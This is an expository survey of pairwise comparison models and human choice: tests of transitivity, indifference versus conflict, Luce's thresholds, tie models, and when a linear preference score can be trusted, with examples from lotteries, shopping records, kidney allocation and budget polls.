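Counting cycles, a simple test of a pairwise model, can miss a problem. In Xing's example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so there is no cycle, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 2 instead of zero.

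*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) tests for linear stochastic transitivity, the assumption that the average result of each comparison equals the difference between the two options' scores. The method finds the best-fitting scores and measures how far the actual results deviate from the differences between them. It therefore uses the size of each result, while the classical test, which Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940, only counts cycles. In a simulation with 30 options, ten comparisons per pair and two inconsistent loops, the new test detected the violation 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the classical test.

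Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected the assumption at the 5% level in every season. This may be because a team's style works better against some opponents than others. Injuries and changes of form could also contribute, since the test assumes that a team's strength stays constant all season. Singh and Davidov designed the test mainly for results that have a size, such as winning margins, and treat simple wins and losses as an extension.

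Xing ran a similar test on 15,001 decisive Arena votes covering 74 pairs of models. Inconsistent loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The result was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06). Differences between voters or requests could also produce inconsistent loops, so the test does not show that attention was responsible.

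The failure was also small, since using one score per model lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin flip. Bakshi and colleagues likewise found that correcting for related models hardly changed the Arena ranking, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. One score per model can therefore produce a good overall ranking but still give the wrong odds for two closely related models.

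These tests work only if the comparisons form loops. If people compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, some set of scores will fit any results perfectly. To test whether near-copies break the model, researchers need to compare them with each other and with the same other options. A data set with only two answers per request has no loops within any request, so researchers can't use it to test whether one score per answer is enough, however many votes they collect.

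## Does a fifty-fifty choice mean that the person is indifferent?

Suppose someone can't decide between two flats at the same rent, one near work and one with a garden. A letting agent asks ten times over several weeks which they would take, and they pick each flat five times. They may be indifferent, valuing the flats exactly equally. They may be making errors, because one flat would suit them better but they can't work out which. Their preference may change, so they want the garden on sunny days and the short commute on wet ones. Or they may be in conflict, because both the garden and the commute matter to them and they can't rank one above the other.

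A difference-based model would give the flats equal scores in all four cases. That is harmless if the person is indifferent, since they lose nothing by taking either flat. But Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that people also choose inconsistently when a comparison is difficult, for instance between health insurance plans. One plan may then be much better, and choosing the wrong one can leave the person much worse off, even when choices split evenly.

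### Improving one option slightly

One way to test for indifference is to make one option slightly better. Suppose the landlord lowers the rent of the garden flat by £5 a month. If the person was indifferent, the two flats were equally good to them at the old rent, so they should now prefer the garden flat and the even split should end. But someone in conflict may still hesitate, as Savage's child did over the pony and the bicycle with a bell, because £5 hardly helps them weigh a garden against a commute.

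The test works only if the person notices the discount and cares about it. The agent can check this by offering the garden flat at both rents. If the person does care about the discount but still hesitates, they aren't indifferent. This doesn't prove that they are conflicted, because errors or changing preferences could also explain the hesitation. Repeating the question straight away gives another clue.

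| Reason for the even split | After a small discount on one flat | If the agent repeats the question at once |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Always takes the discounted flat | Could give either answer |
| Errors | Still close to even | Same answer, unless they think again |
| Changing preference | Still close to even | Same answer |
| Conflict | May still be close to even | May switch |

Philosophers disagree about what this kind of conflict is. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides one being better, the other being better, or both being equally good. If two options are on a par, a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague, so over some range of rents there is no definite answer to whether the garden flat is better. Under both views, the person could still hesitate after a small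 discount, so counting choices can't settle the dispute.

### Preferences that change

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe a professor who meets a student at the alumni centre, the library or the coffee shop. Given two of these places to choose from, she always picks the one nearer to her classroom, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent every day, but over the three days she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her combined choices form a cycle, just as the combined votes of people who disagree can.

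This explanation has limits that researchers can test. If someone prefers x to y on 90% of occasions and y to z on 90%, they must hold both preferences on at least 80% of occasions, and therefore prefer x to z at least that often. In general, a person whose ranking changes but is always consistent must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to a 1969 experiment from which Tversky had concluded that people's preferences between gambles can be circular. Six of his eight participants violated it, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. In a new experiment, 18 people chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. Only two of the 54 sets of choices violated the condition significantly, and both came from the same person.

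So a person's choices can vary, and even seem circular, when their preferences are consistent at every moment. But meeting the condition doesn't show why a choice is close to even. Choice rates between one third and two thirds always meet it, so someone who tossed a coin every time would also meet it.

Differences between people can have the same effect, as with the children who all liked bells but disagreed about ponies. Si discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. This may be because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but the figures also fit a population in which some people prefer chocolate and others prefer fruit. But no mixture of people who each have a single score for every option could produce rates of 90%, 90% and 60%.

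### Asking three times in a row

Someone whose preference depends on the weather should give the same answer twice within a minute. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles, who chose between lotteries with four equally likely prizes. When the repeated questions were spread out, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one of them. When the students knew that each question would appear three times in a row, 71% still did.

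The table shows five of the ten questions. The prizes are in tokens worth five cents each.

| First lottery | Second lottery | Difference in average prize | Changed answer, spread out | Changed answer, in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 18, 18 | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 0.5 | 6% | Not asked |
| 23, 23, 30, 30 | 5, 5, 5, 31 | 15 | 3% | 1% |
| 38, 38, 38, 77 | 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 39% | 48% |
| 10, 10, 90, 90 | 32, 45, 45, 56 | 5.5 | 45% | 45% |
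| 13, 30, 51, 81 | 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 51% | 38% |

The two lotteries in the first row are nearly identical. The first is worth only two and a half cents more on average, but it can't turn out worse, and hardly anyone changed their answer. In the third row, the difference in average prize is more than 14 times as large, yet far more people changed their answers, because each lottery has an advantage that the other lacks.

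Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that people waver when neither option is clearly better, and that closeness in expected utility explains little. This seems to conflict with the finding by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues that people are less consistent near indifference. But Agranov and Ortoleva measured utility more roughly, using a single investment decision in which 30 of the 78 students they could analyse invested everything they had. They also chose their hard questions because people in a pilot had taken a long time over them and split almost evenly, so the options in these questions may have been close in value for many of the students.

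#### Choosing at random on purpose

Most of those who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row seem to have done so deliberately. The experimenters paid out on one randomly chosen round, so someone who picked the first lottery twice and the second once had in effect given themselves a one-in-three chance of the second. Students took a median of seven seconds over a hard question the first time and two seconds over each repetition. Two seconds is about as long as they needed to move the mouse, so they were probably carrying out a plan rather than judging the lotteries again.

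The students' own explanations support this. Two coders classified the explanations of students who had changed their answer when the same question was asked several times in a row, and they agreed on 52. Of these students, 41 said they had changed their answer on purpose, often to spread their risk. Six said they had changed their minds, and only one said the options were equally good.

In some rounds, students could pay one token to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. An indifferent student would have had no reason to pay, since choosing either lottery directly was free and just as good.

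The stakes in the main experiment were small, but when Agranov and Ortoleva raised them tenfold for one question, 13 of 26 students still changed their answers. People also give inconsistent answers outside the laboratory. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a German university admissions system that asked applicants for several rankings and used one at random. About 14% of applicants submitted contradictory rankings, although they had no strategic reason to.

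Deliberate randomization can't be the whole explanation. In the main experiment, 23% of the students changed their answers only when the repetitions were spread out, as people would if their preferences changed or they occasionally made errors. The experiment also can't rule out preferences that change within seconds.

### How much improvement ends the hesitation?

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva ran what amounts to a small-improvement test with many steps. Students at the University of California, Irvine, went down a list in which one option stayed the same and the other improved with each row. In each row, they could take either option or set the probability of getting each one, in steps of 10%. A person who maximizes expected utility can be indifferent in at most one row, so they have no reason to randomize in more than one.

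Of the 148 students in the main analysis, about three quarters randomized over a range of rows in at least two of three such lists, and 21% never did. When the fixed option was a 50% chance of $20, they randomized, on average, when the sure amount was between $5.30 and $11.90. So adding a dollar or two to the sure amount often did not stop them from randomizing.

Luce's idea of a fixed threshold can't easily explain such a wide range. If every dollar counts equally, a range of $6.60 implies that people can't notice differences in value smaller than $3.30. They would then have no preference between $7 and $10, which is absurd. People must find it harder to compare money with a lottery than to compare two sums of money.

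This is good evidence against indifference but weaker evidence of conflict. People may randomize because they can't rank the options, or because they like a mixture better than either option alone. The wording also matters. The 2022 overview by Agranov and Ortoleva mentions an experiment in which people could answer "I am not sure what to choose" and receive one of the options at random, but did so less than 10% of the time. A scale from 0 to 10 may encourage people to pick numbers in the middle.

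#### Asking people how sure they are

In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) asked people directly how sure they were of their preferences. Participants compared a lottery with a rising list of guaranteed amounts and marked where they were sure they preferred the lottery, where they were sure they preferred the money, and where they were unsure. For a lottery with a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17, someone might be sure of preferring the lottery up to £23 and the money from £27, and unsure in between. Participants also marked a single point at which they would switch, which determined their payment.

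When people valued the same lottery again, their switching points varied more if they had reported wider ranges of uncertainty. The ranges did not systematically shrink or grow with repetition, which makes it less likely that participants were unsure merely because the task was new. But participants weren't paid more for reporting their uncertainty accurately, and someone with a precise preference could have marked a few rows as uncertain to please the researchers. The link between wider ranges and more variable switching points is some evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty came from conflict or from difficulty in judging a real preference.

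### Models with a third answer

If people can say "tie" or "undecided", the model needs a probability for that answer. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model provide one. In the version that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, an option wins only if it seems better by more than a threshold:

P(x wins) = γ_x / (γ_x + θγ_y)

Here γ is an option's strength, and θ is at least 1. A larger θ means a higher threshold and more ties. Swapping x and y gives the chance that y wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Roger Davidson's 1970 version instead gives the tie its own strength, ν√(γ_x γ_y), and the probability of each of the three answers is its strength divided by the sum of all three. The table compares the two models for θ = 2 and ν = 1.

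| Model | Strengths of x and y | x wins | Tie | y wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Rao–Kupper | 9 to 1 | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| Davidson | 9 to 1 | 69% | 23% | 8% |

The difference between the two models matters to anyone who discards ties. In Davidson's model, the remaining votes still favour x by 9 to 1. In Rao and Kupper's, they favour x by almost 16 to 1, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would exaggerate the preference for x.

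In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the score difference and is highest when the scores are equal, so neither can distinguish indifference from conflict. Both also fit poorly with the Arena votes, where ties were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) mention a broader set of models by McElfresh and colleagues (2021). Some attribute indecision to a small difference in utility, others to how desirable the options are. When McElfresh and colleagues asked people which patient should receive a kidney, people often said they were undecided if given that option.

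#### Separating conflict from indifference

Flanigan and Si treat a person as having several priorities, such as a short commute and a garden. They add up the evidence for each option separately, weighting each priority by its importance. If s⁺ is the evidence for x and s⁻ the evidence for y, the total evidence is r = s⁺ + s⁻ and the net evidence is κ = s⁺ − s⁻. The person is

- indifferent if r is below a threshold τ_r
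- in conflict if r reaches τ_r but |κ| is less than τ_κ × r
- decided otherwise

In the following example, both thresholds are 0.25.

| Evidence for x | Evidence for y | Total | Net | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Indifferent |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Prefers x |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | In conflict |

A Bradley–Terry model uses only the net evidence, so it would predict the same choice rate in all three rows. Flanigan and Si's model works like Rao and Kupper's, but its threshold rises with the total evidence, so a decision is harder when there is much evidence for both options.

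Their definition of indifference is broader than the usual one because it covers any pair with little at stake. Raising the evidence for x in the first row from 0.12 to 0.14 leaves the person indifferent, so this kind of indifference can persist after a small improvement. The definition also works poorly for near-copies. When the attributes are almost the same, the total evidence is small, so the person counts as indifferent under the model even if one option is better in every respect. Yet hardly anyone in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment wavered between a lottery and a near-copy that was slightly better.

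#### What forced answers cost in simulations

Flanigan and Si used computer simulations to study what happens when undecided people have to choose. They simulated 40 people with different priorities, who compared candidates described by five features. A separate program chose the questions and estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. It used a Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people followed other rules whenever they were undecided.

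| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the learned rule's choices were for the person than the best available ones, as a share of the difference between the best and worst choices. Coin tosses did little harm on average because they favoured no feature. A consistent bias did more harm because the program counted it as a preference. The estimated weights were less accurate than the small average losses suggest, with errors 14% to 24% as large as the maximum possible.

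Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced answers, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When the program discarded undecided answers, the error after 100 questions was 0.34. Asking whether people were indifferent or in conflict made almost no difference. When people were undecided about nearly everything, forced answers worked better.

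Real people would probably provide less information than the simulated people in Flanigan and Si's study. The simulated people reported indifference without any error, so each such answer showed exactly which side of a threshold they were on. Duffy and Smith's participants were much less reliable, and hardly ever declared indifference every time they saw the same pair of lines. Flanigan and Si also acknowledge that people might say "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing, and that the gains may be smaller when a program doesn't select the questions.

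## How can one mark off the pairs on which a linear model is reliable?

A linear pairwise model can be unreliable when two options are so close in value that people often pick the worse one, or when their attributes differ so much that a weighted sum no longer measures their value accurately. The pairs between these limits make up the model's trusted range.

### Luce's threshold

Luce's semiorder provides the lower limit. A person prefers x to y only if

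u(x) > u(y) + δ

where u is an option's score and δ is the threshold. Luce calls a lack of preference indifference.

Indifference in this sense is not transitive. Suppose the coffee drinker's threshold is one cube of sugar, or 100 steps along the row of 401 cups. The drinker then has no preference between cups 1 and 81, or between cups 81 and 161, but prefers cup 1 to cup 161. Ordinary utility theory doesn't allow this. It treats two options as equally good whenever a person has no preference between them, so indifference between neighbouring cups would imply that one cube of sugar is as good as five. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the ordinary theory as an idealization that sets the threshold to zero.

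Preferences with a threshold still have to follow rules. Dziewulski (2016), in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*, lists two, besides the obvious one that nobody prefers an option to itself:

- If someone prefers a to b and c to d, they also prefer a to d or c to b.
- If someone prefers a to b and b to c, then for any fourth option d, they prefer a to d or d to c.

The second rule holds because a is more than two thresholds ahead of c, so d can't be within one threshold of both. For a finite set of options, any preferences that follow these rules fit Luce's formula.

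Comparisons above the threshold can also reveal the order of options that are too close to compare directly. The coffee drinker has no preference between cups 1 and 51, or between cups 51 and 121, but prefers cup 1 to cup 121. Cup 1 must therefore score higher than cup 51.

Luce's model doesn't predict how people choose when the difference in value is below the threshold. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) predicts these choices by combining the semiorder with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, people first discard any option that is clearly worse than another, then choose among the rest with Bradley–Terry odds. A choice is therefore uncertain only when the difference in value is small, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry model always gives the worse option some chance.

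### Estimating a threshold from repeated choices

Because real choice rates rise gradually, δ is usually the gap at which people choose the better option 75% of the time. If the noise is logistic with scale s, the chance of choosing an option that is better by d is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

This equals 75% when e^(d/s) = 3, which gives d = s × ln 3, or about 1.1s. Other rates give other thresholds.

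| Chooses the better option | Difference in value required |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4s |
| 75% | 1.1s |
| 90% | 2.2s |
| 99% | 4.6s |

Researchers can estimate a threshold by offering pairs with different gaps many times, fitting a curve to the choice rates and finding the gap at which the curve reaches 75%. For Duffy and Smith's lines of about 240 pixels, interpolating between the observed rates gives a threshold of about 7 pixels, or 3% of the length.

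Preferences are harder to measure because value has no standard unit. A fitted Bradley–Terry model expresses its scores in units of noise, so its 75% threshold is always 1.1. Someone whose choices are less noisy gets larger weights, not a lower threshold. We can make the threshold meaningful by converting it into the units of an attribute. If every extra £10 of rent lowers a flat's score by 0.2, the threshold is a rent difference of £55.

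People's reports of indifference can give a different figure. In Rao and Kupper's model of ties, the parameter θ equals e^δ, with δ measured in units of noise. If we treat Duffy and Smith's lines that differed by 1 pixel as equal, the 18.6% of trials in which people declared indifference imply a δ of about 0.4, a third of the 75% threshold. People were therefore willing to state a preference even when the difference was too small for them to choose reliably.

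A threshold can also improve predictions. *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models* (Krishnan, 1977) added one to the two-option logit model, which uses the Bradley–Terry curve. Krishnan tested the combined model on how travellers reached the commuter rail service from Lindenwold, New Jersey, to Philadelphia. It predicted the choices of travellers left out of the fitting significantly better than the ordinary logit model. This is some evidence that people ignore small differences, but it comes from a single kind of choice.

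### Estimating a threshold from shopping

Dziewulski's method needs only shopping records. Suppose apples cost £2 a kilo and pears £1, and a shopper buys 6 kilos of apples and 4 of pears for £16. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 kilos of apples and 6 of pears, again for £16. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only £14, so the shopper seems to prefer each basket to the other.

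A threshold can explain this contradiction. In the first week, the shopper could have afforded the second basket with about 14% more of everything (16/14). Suppose they would notice a 10% increase. Then the second basket enlarged by 10% is better than the original second basket by more than δ. The shopper could have bought this enlarged basket in the first week but didn't, so it can't be better than the first basket by more than δ. The first basket must therefore be better than the second, but the same argument applied to the next week shows the opposite. The contradiction disappears only if the shopper doesn't notice increases smaller than about 14%.

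With longer records, Dziewulski's method checks all such cycles of purchases and finds the smallest threshold that removes every contradiction. He applied it to supermarket checkout records of food purchases by 494 households. The records of 396 households contained contradictions, and the median threshold for those households was about 7%.

That figure could be too low, because it is the smallest threshold that fits the purchases. It could also be too high, since a household that had guests one week or grew tired of apples would produce contradictions even if it noticed every difference. The other 98 households may also overlook small differences, even though their purchases don't show it.

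Economists often interpret the same contradictions as waste. Their usual measure, the critical cost-efficiency index, shows how much a shopper's budgets would have to shrink to make the purchases consistent. For the shopper with the apples and pears, it is 14/16, or 87.5%. In *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, Dziewulski (2018) proved that this index is the inverse of a just noticeable difference. The shopper may be wasting 12.5% of the budget or failing to notice differences below 14%, and the purchases fit both explanations equally well.

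### How far a linear score can be trusted

A linear-in-features model assumes that each extra unit of an attribute adds the same value, which is usually false. The tenth hour of a laptop's battery life, for example, probably adds less than the second. But a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so a linear score can approximate value well for options close to a reference option, such as a typical laptop. The rule derived below for how close they must be is original and untested, although it uses only Luce's threshold and a standard result from calculus.

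Let h be the list of attribute differences between an option and the reference, w the weights, and |h| the distance between the two options (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The linear model predicts a gap in value of w·h, and its weights match the true slopes at the reference. If the slope of the true value changes by at most b per unit of distance, then at distance t from the reference it differs from the model's slope by at most bt. Adding up these errors from 0 to |h| gives a total error in the predicted gap of at most b|h|²/2.

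A pair is therefore safe if

|w·h| ≥ δ + b|h|²/2

Even if the largest possible error goes against the prediction, the better option is still ahead by at least δ. The first term on the right excludes near ties. The second excludes pairs whose attributes are too far apart, because doubling all the differences doubles the predicted gap but quadruples the possible error.

If neither option is the reference, h is the difference between the two options, and the maximum error is b times the distance between them times their average distance from the reference. Two nearly identical options can therefore fail the test if both are far from the reference.

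#### An example with one attribute

Suppose the true value is u(h) = h − 0.05h². The slope at the reference is 1, so the linear model predicts a gap of h. The slope changes by 0.1 per unit of h, so b is 0.1 and the error is 0.05h².

The rule guarantees only that the model ranks the right option higher. At h = 10, the model predicts a gap of 10 when the true gap is 5. Anyone who also needs the size of the gap has to limit the error, for example to 10% of the prediction. This requires 0.05h² ≤ 0.1h, so h can be at most 2.

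The lower limit depends on the noise. With s = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55, and h − 0.05h² reaches it at h = 0.57, so the trusted range is about 0.57 to 2. The table shows the choice rates for this case.

| h | Predicted gap | True gap | Predicted choice rate | True choice rate | In the trusted range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.198 | 60% | 60% | No, too close in value |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 88% | 87% | Yes |
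| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 98% | 97% | Yes, just |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | No, gap twice too large |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | Almost 100% | 50% | No, really a tie |

With s = 2, the threshold rises to 2.2, and the true gap reaches it only at h = 2.5. But the linear model is accurate enough only up to h = 2, where people choose the better option 71% of the time. The trusted range is therefore empty, as it is whenever s is above about 1.6.

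The predicted rate in the table's first row is correct, but the lower limit excludes the pair because a single choice would go to the worse option 40% of the time. The limit also protects against influences that this example leaves out, such as a habit of taking the item on the right, which matter most when the options are nearly equal. In the row for h = 10, both choice rates are close to 100%, so the error in the predicted gap would be hard to detect from choices.

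#### Finding the curvature

The rule needs a value for b, which researchers can estimate by adding squared attributes and products of attributes to the model, or by checking whether weights fitted to nearby pairs differ from those fitted to distant ones. If an option's value jumps, as a key's does when its notch reaches the right depth, no finite b exists, and the rule can't show that the model is reliable for pairs with one option on each side of the jump.

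The distance |h| also depends on the units. Measuring battery life in minutes instead of hours would make |h| much larger for the same two laptops. A sensible choice is to scale the attributes so that one unit of each matters about equally to the chooser, or to use logarithms where people respond to relative differences.

Another solution is to fit a curved score instead of a linear one. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes models that can learn many shapes of curve and estimate how uncertain their predictions are. One of them includes Luce's threshold. However, the predictions of such models for options unlike any in the data still depend on assumptions about the curve.

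### Large differences that cancel out

On a graph of the attribute differences, near ties form a band that stretches far beyond any ball around the reference. Excluding every pair whose attributes are closer than some fixed distance would be a simpler rule, but it would remove only the pairs inside such a ball and miss the near ties outside it.

Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5, and one option has one unit more of the first attribute and two units less of the second than the other option. The predicted gap in value is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the model predicts a tie even though the options are 2.2 units apart. The table compares a minimum distance of 1 with a minimum gap in value of 0.55, leaving out curvature for now.

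| Attribute difference | Distance | Gap in value | Excluded by distance? | Excluded by value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.5 | No | No |
| (1, −2) | 2.2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| (3, −5) | 5.8 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

The distance rule discards the second pair, in which one option is clearly better on both attributes, and keeps the last two, in which the advantages almost cancel out.

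Curvature makes the band wider as the distance grows. With b = 0.1, the differences (1, 0) and (5, −8) both have a predicted gap of 1, but the error can be as large as 0.05 for the first and 4.45 for the second. The model can therefore be trusted to pick the better option in the first pair but not in the second. When large advantages offset each other, even a small error in how the model values one of them can reverse the result.

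### Thresholds that depend on the kind of pair

A single threshold for all pairs is convenient but often wrong. The threshold was about five times as large for rectangles of different shapes as for similar ones, according to estimates by He and Natenzon. Si gives the example of laptops, which are hard to value but easy to compare when they differ only in colour.

A threshold estimated from hard trade-offs would exclude Savage's two bicycles, although every child picks the one with the bell. A threshold estimated from such easy pairs would include many trade-offs that people can't judge reliably. In the moderate utility model, where noise depends on the pair, the threshold is proportional to the distance between the options. The excluded band then becomes a wedge that narrows to a point as the attributes converge, so the two bicycles would be included. In practice, the threshold also needs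 a minimum because of the noise floor.

Thresholds can also vary between people and occasions. Dziewulski models shoppers whose underlying preferences stay the same while their ability to notice differences changes between purchases. The simplest precaution is to estimate δ separately for near-copies and for trade-offs, and to use the larger value for pairs that don't clearly belong to either group.

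### Checking the range against real choices

Since δ and b are only estimates, researchers should test the resulting range on choices that they did not use to fit the model:

1. Set some pairs aside and fit the model to the others.
2. Offer each of the reserved pairs several times to the same people, on separate occasions and in both orders.
3. Group the reserved pairs by the gap that the model predicts, and divide each group again by how far apart the attributes are.
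4. In every group, compare the predicted choice rate with the observed one.

Showing each pair in both orders helps separate a preference for an option from a habit of choosing one side. If someone picks an option 80% of the time when it is on the right and 60% when it is on the left, the 70% average mostly reflects the option, and the difference reflects its position. Grouping pairs by both predicted gap and distance can reveal errors that cancel out when pairs are grouped by gap alone. If the model's predicted probabilities are too close to 50% for near-copies and too far from 50% for trade-offs, they could still look accurate on average across all pairs with the same predicted gap.

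The pattern of errors suggests what is wrong.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Near-copies produce clearer preferences than predicted | The options share noise, or their similarity makes the remaining difference stand out |
| Choices between near-copies are closer to 50% than predicted | People overlook the difference |
| Choices between distant options are closer to 50% than predicted | The trade-off is hard, or people weigh the attributes differently |
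| People favour the option with the lower score | The true value is curved, or the model lacks an important attribute |
| The overall rate is near 50%, but each person keeps giving the same answer | The population is divided |

The check needs a lot of data. With 400 independent choices in a group, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Three levels of gap and three of distance make nine groups, which requires 3,600 choices in total, and more if the same people answer repeatedly, because repeated answers count for less than independent ones.

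### Who should get the kidney?

Researchers did much of this check in two studies of moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two experiments had 52 participants, who each gave at least 300 answers in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers varied which patient was on the left. The table shows two of these pairs.

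| | First pair: A | First pair: B | Second pair: A | Second pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of all answers | 99.2% | 0.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% |

Participants gave their own most frequent answer 99.0% of the time on average in the first pair and 85.8% in the second. The patients differ in all five attributes in both pairs, so the number of differences can't explain the gap. In the first pair, nearly all the differences favour patient A, while in the second, patient B has waited longer and could work more. We would expect this pattern if near ties form a band around equal value.

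In another pair, which had the most even vote, patient A received 52.9% of all answers, but participants gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score only about 60% on this measure, because one answer comes up more often by chance. Most of the even split came from differences between people.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a linear pairwise model to each participant's answers. In the three controversial pairs, people were more consistent when the model scored the two patients further apart. The correlation was 0.43, so the score gap accounted for about 18% of the variation in consistency. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the most evenly divided pair). They corrected a choice in fewer than 2% of trials, so slips of the mouse are unlikely to explain these departures.

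This analysis was partly circular, because the researchers included the repeated pairs when they estimated the weights. If someone kept changing their answer to a pair, that alone would make the two patients' scores closer. But the researchers also scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, which removed differences in how noisy people's choices were and may have weakened the correlation.

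In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided the circularity by estimating each person's weights only from pairs that did not repeat. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the model gave the patients similar scores.

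The design also varied the trade-offs. In two of the repeated pairs, seven of the eight attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two others, two attributes favoured each patient and four were equal. People were more consistent on the seven-against-one pairs, although those patients differed on eight attributes rather than four.

Both studies support a lower limit based on the gap in value rather than the distance between attributes. They don't show that the predicted choice rates were correct, because a model that exaggerated every gap threefold would produce the same correlations.

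#### Weights that change

The trusted range can also move if people change how much weight they give to each attribute. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each session and compared the predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average. Models fitted to the answers of a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89.3%, so more than half of the disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed, because a session contained only 60 answers.

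The rest could be random error or real change. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed slightly less when more time had passed between the sessions. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant while discussing it. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life.

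Such changes affect predictions. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than average with the 147 for whom both were more stable. A Bradley–Terry model that computed scores with a neural network made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the less stable group. In three of four tests, errors for that group also became more frequent over time. A range that researchers check one week may therefore not hold for the same person later.

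### Dividing a public budget

A model can fit poorly even after researchers allow for near ties, in which case near ties don't explain most of its errors. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) shows this with polls in Israel. Participants first entered their ideal division of a public budget, for example between defence, education and health, and then chose between other budgets shown in pairs.

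The researchers tested five models that score a budget by comparing it with the person's ideal. Like linear models, these use one fixed formula for everyone, but they are not linear in the features. Suppose someone's ideal is 50%, 30% and 20% for three issues. A model that adds up the deviations ranks 41, 30 and 29 above 43, 40 and 17, because the totals are 18 and 20. A model that uses straight-line distance ranks the second budget higher, because it penalizes large deviations more heavily. A third model scores a budget only by the issue that receives the smallest fraction of its ideal amount, and ranks 43, 26 and 31 above both.

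In ten polls about budgets with four issues, each participant answered ten questions on which two of the models disagreed. Of the 708 sets of answers, 41.8% matched one of the two models on all ten questions. Amster and colleagues then stopped counting mismatches where the model's scores for the two options differed by no more than 15%. The share rose only to 45.5%, so near ties explained very little of the misfit.

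Occasional careless answers don't explain it either. If everyone followed one of the models but slipped 8% of the time, about 43% of people would match on all ten questions and another 38% on nine. In the polls, only about a tenth matched on exactly nine, so the models seem to have the wrong functional form for many participants.

But the polls contained few near ties, because the researchers had selected pairs on which the two models disagreed as strongly as possible. The results therefore show that a model can fail badly on pairs for which it predicts a clear preference, but not how many errors near ties would cause in an ordinary set of pairs. The researchers also excluded over 40% of participants in the four-issue polls because those participants didn't choose their own ideal budget when it was one of the options.

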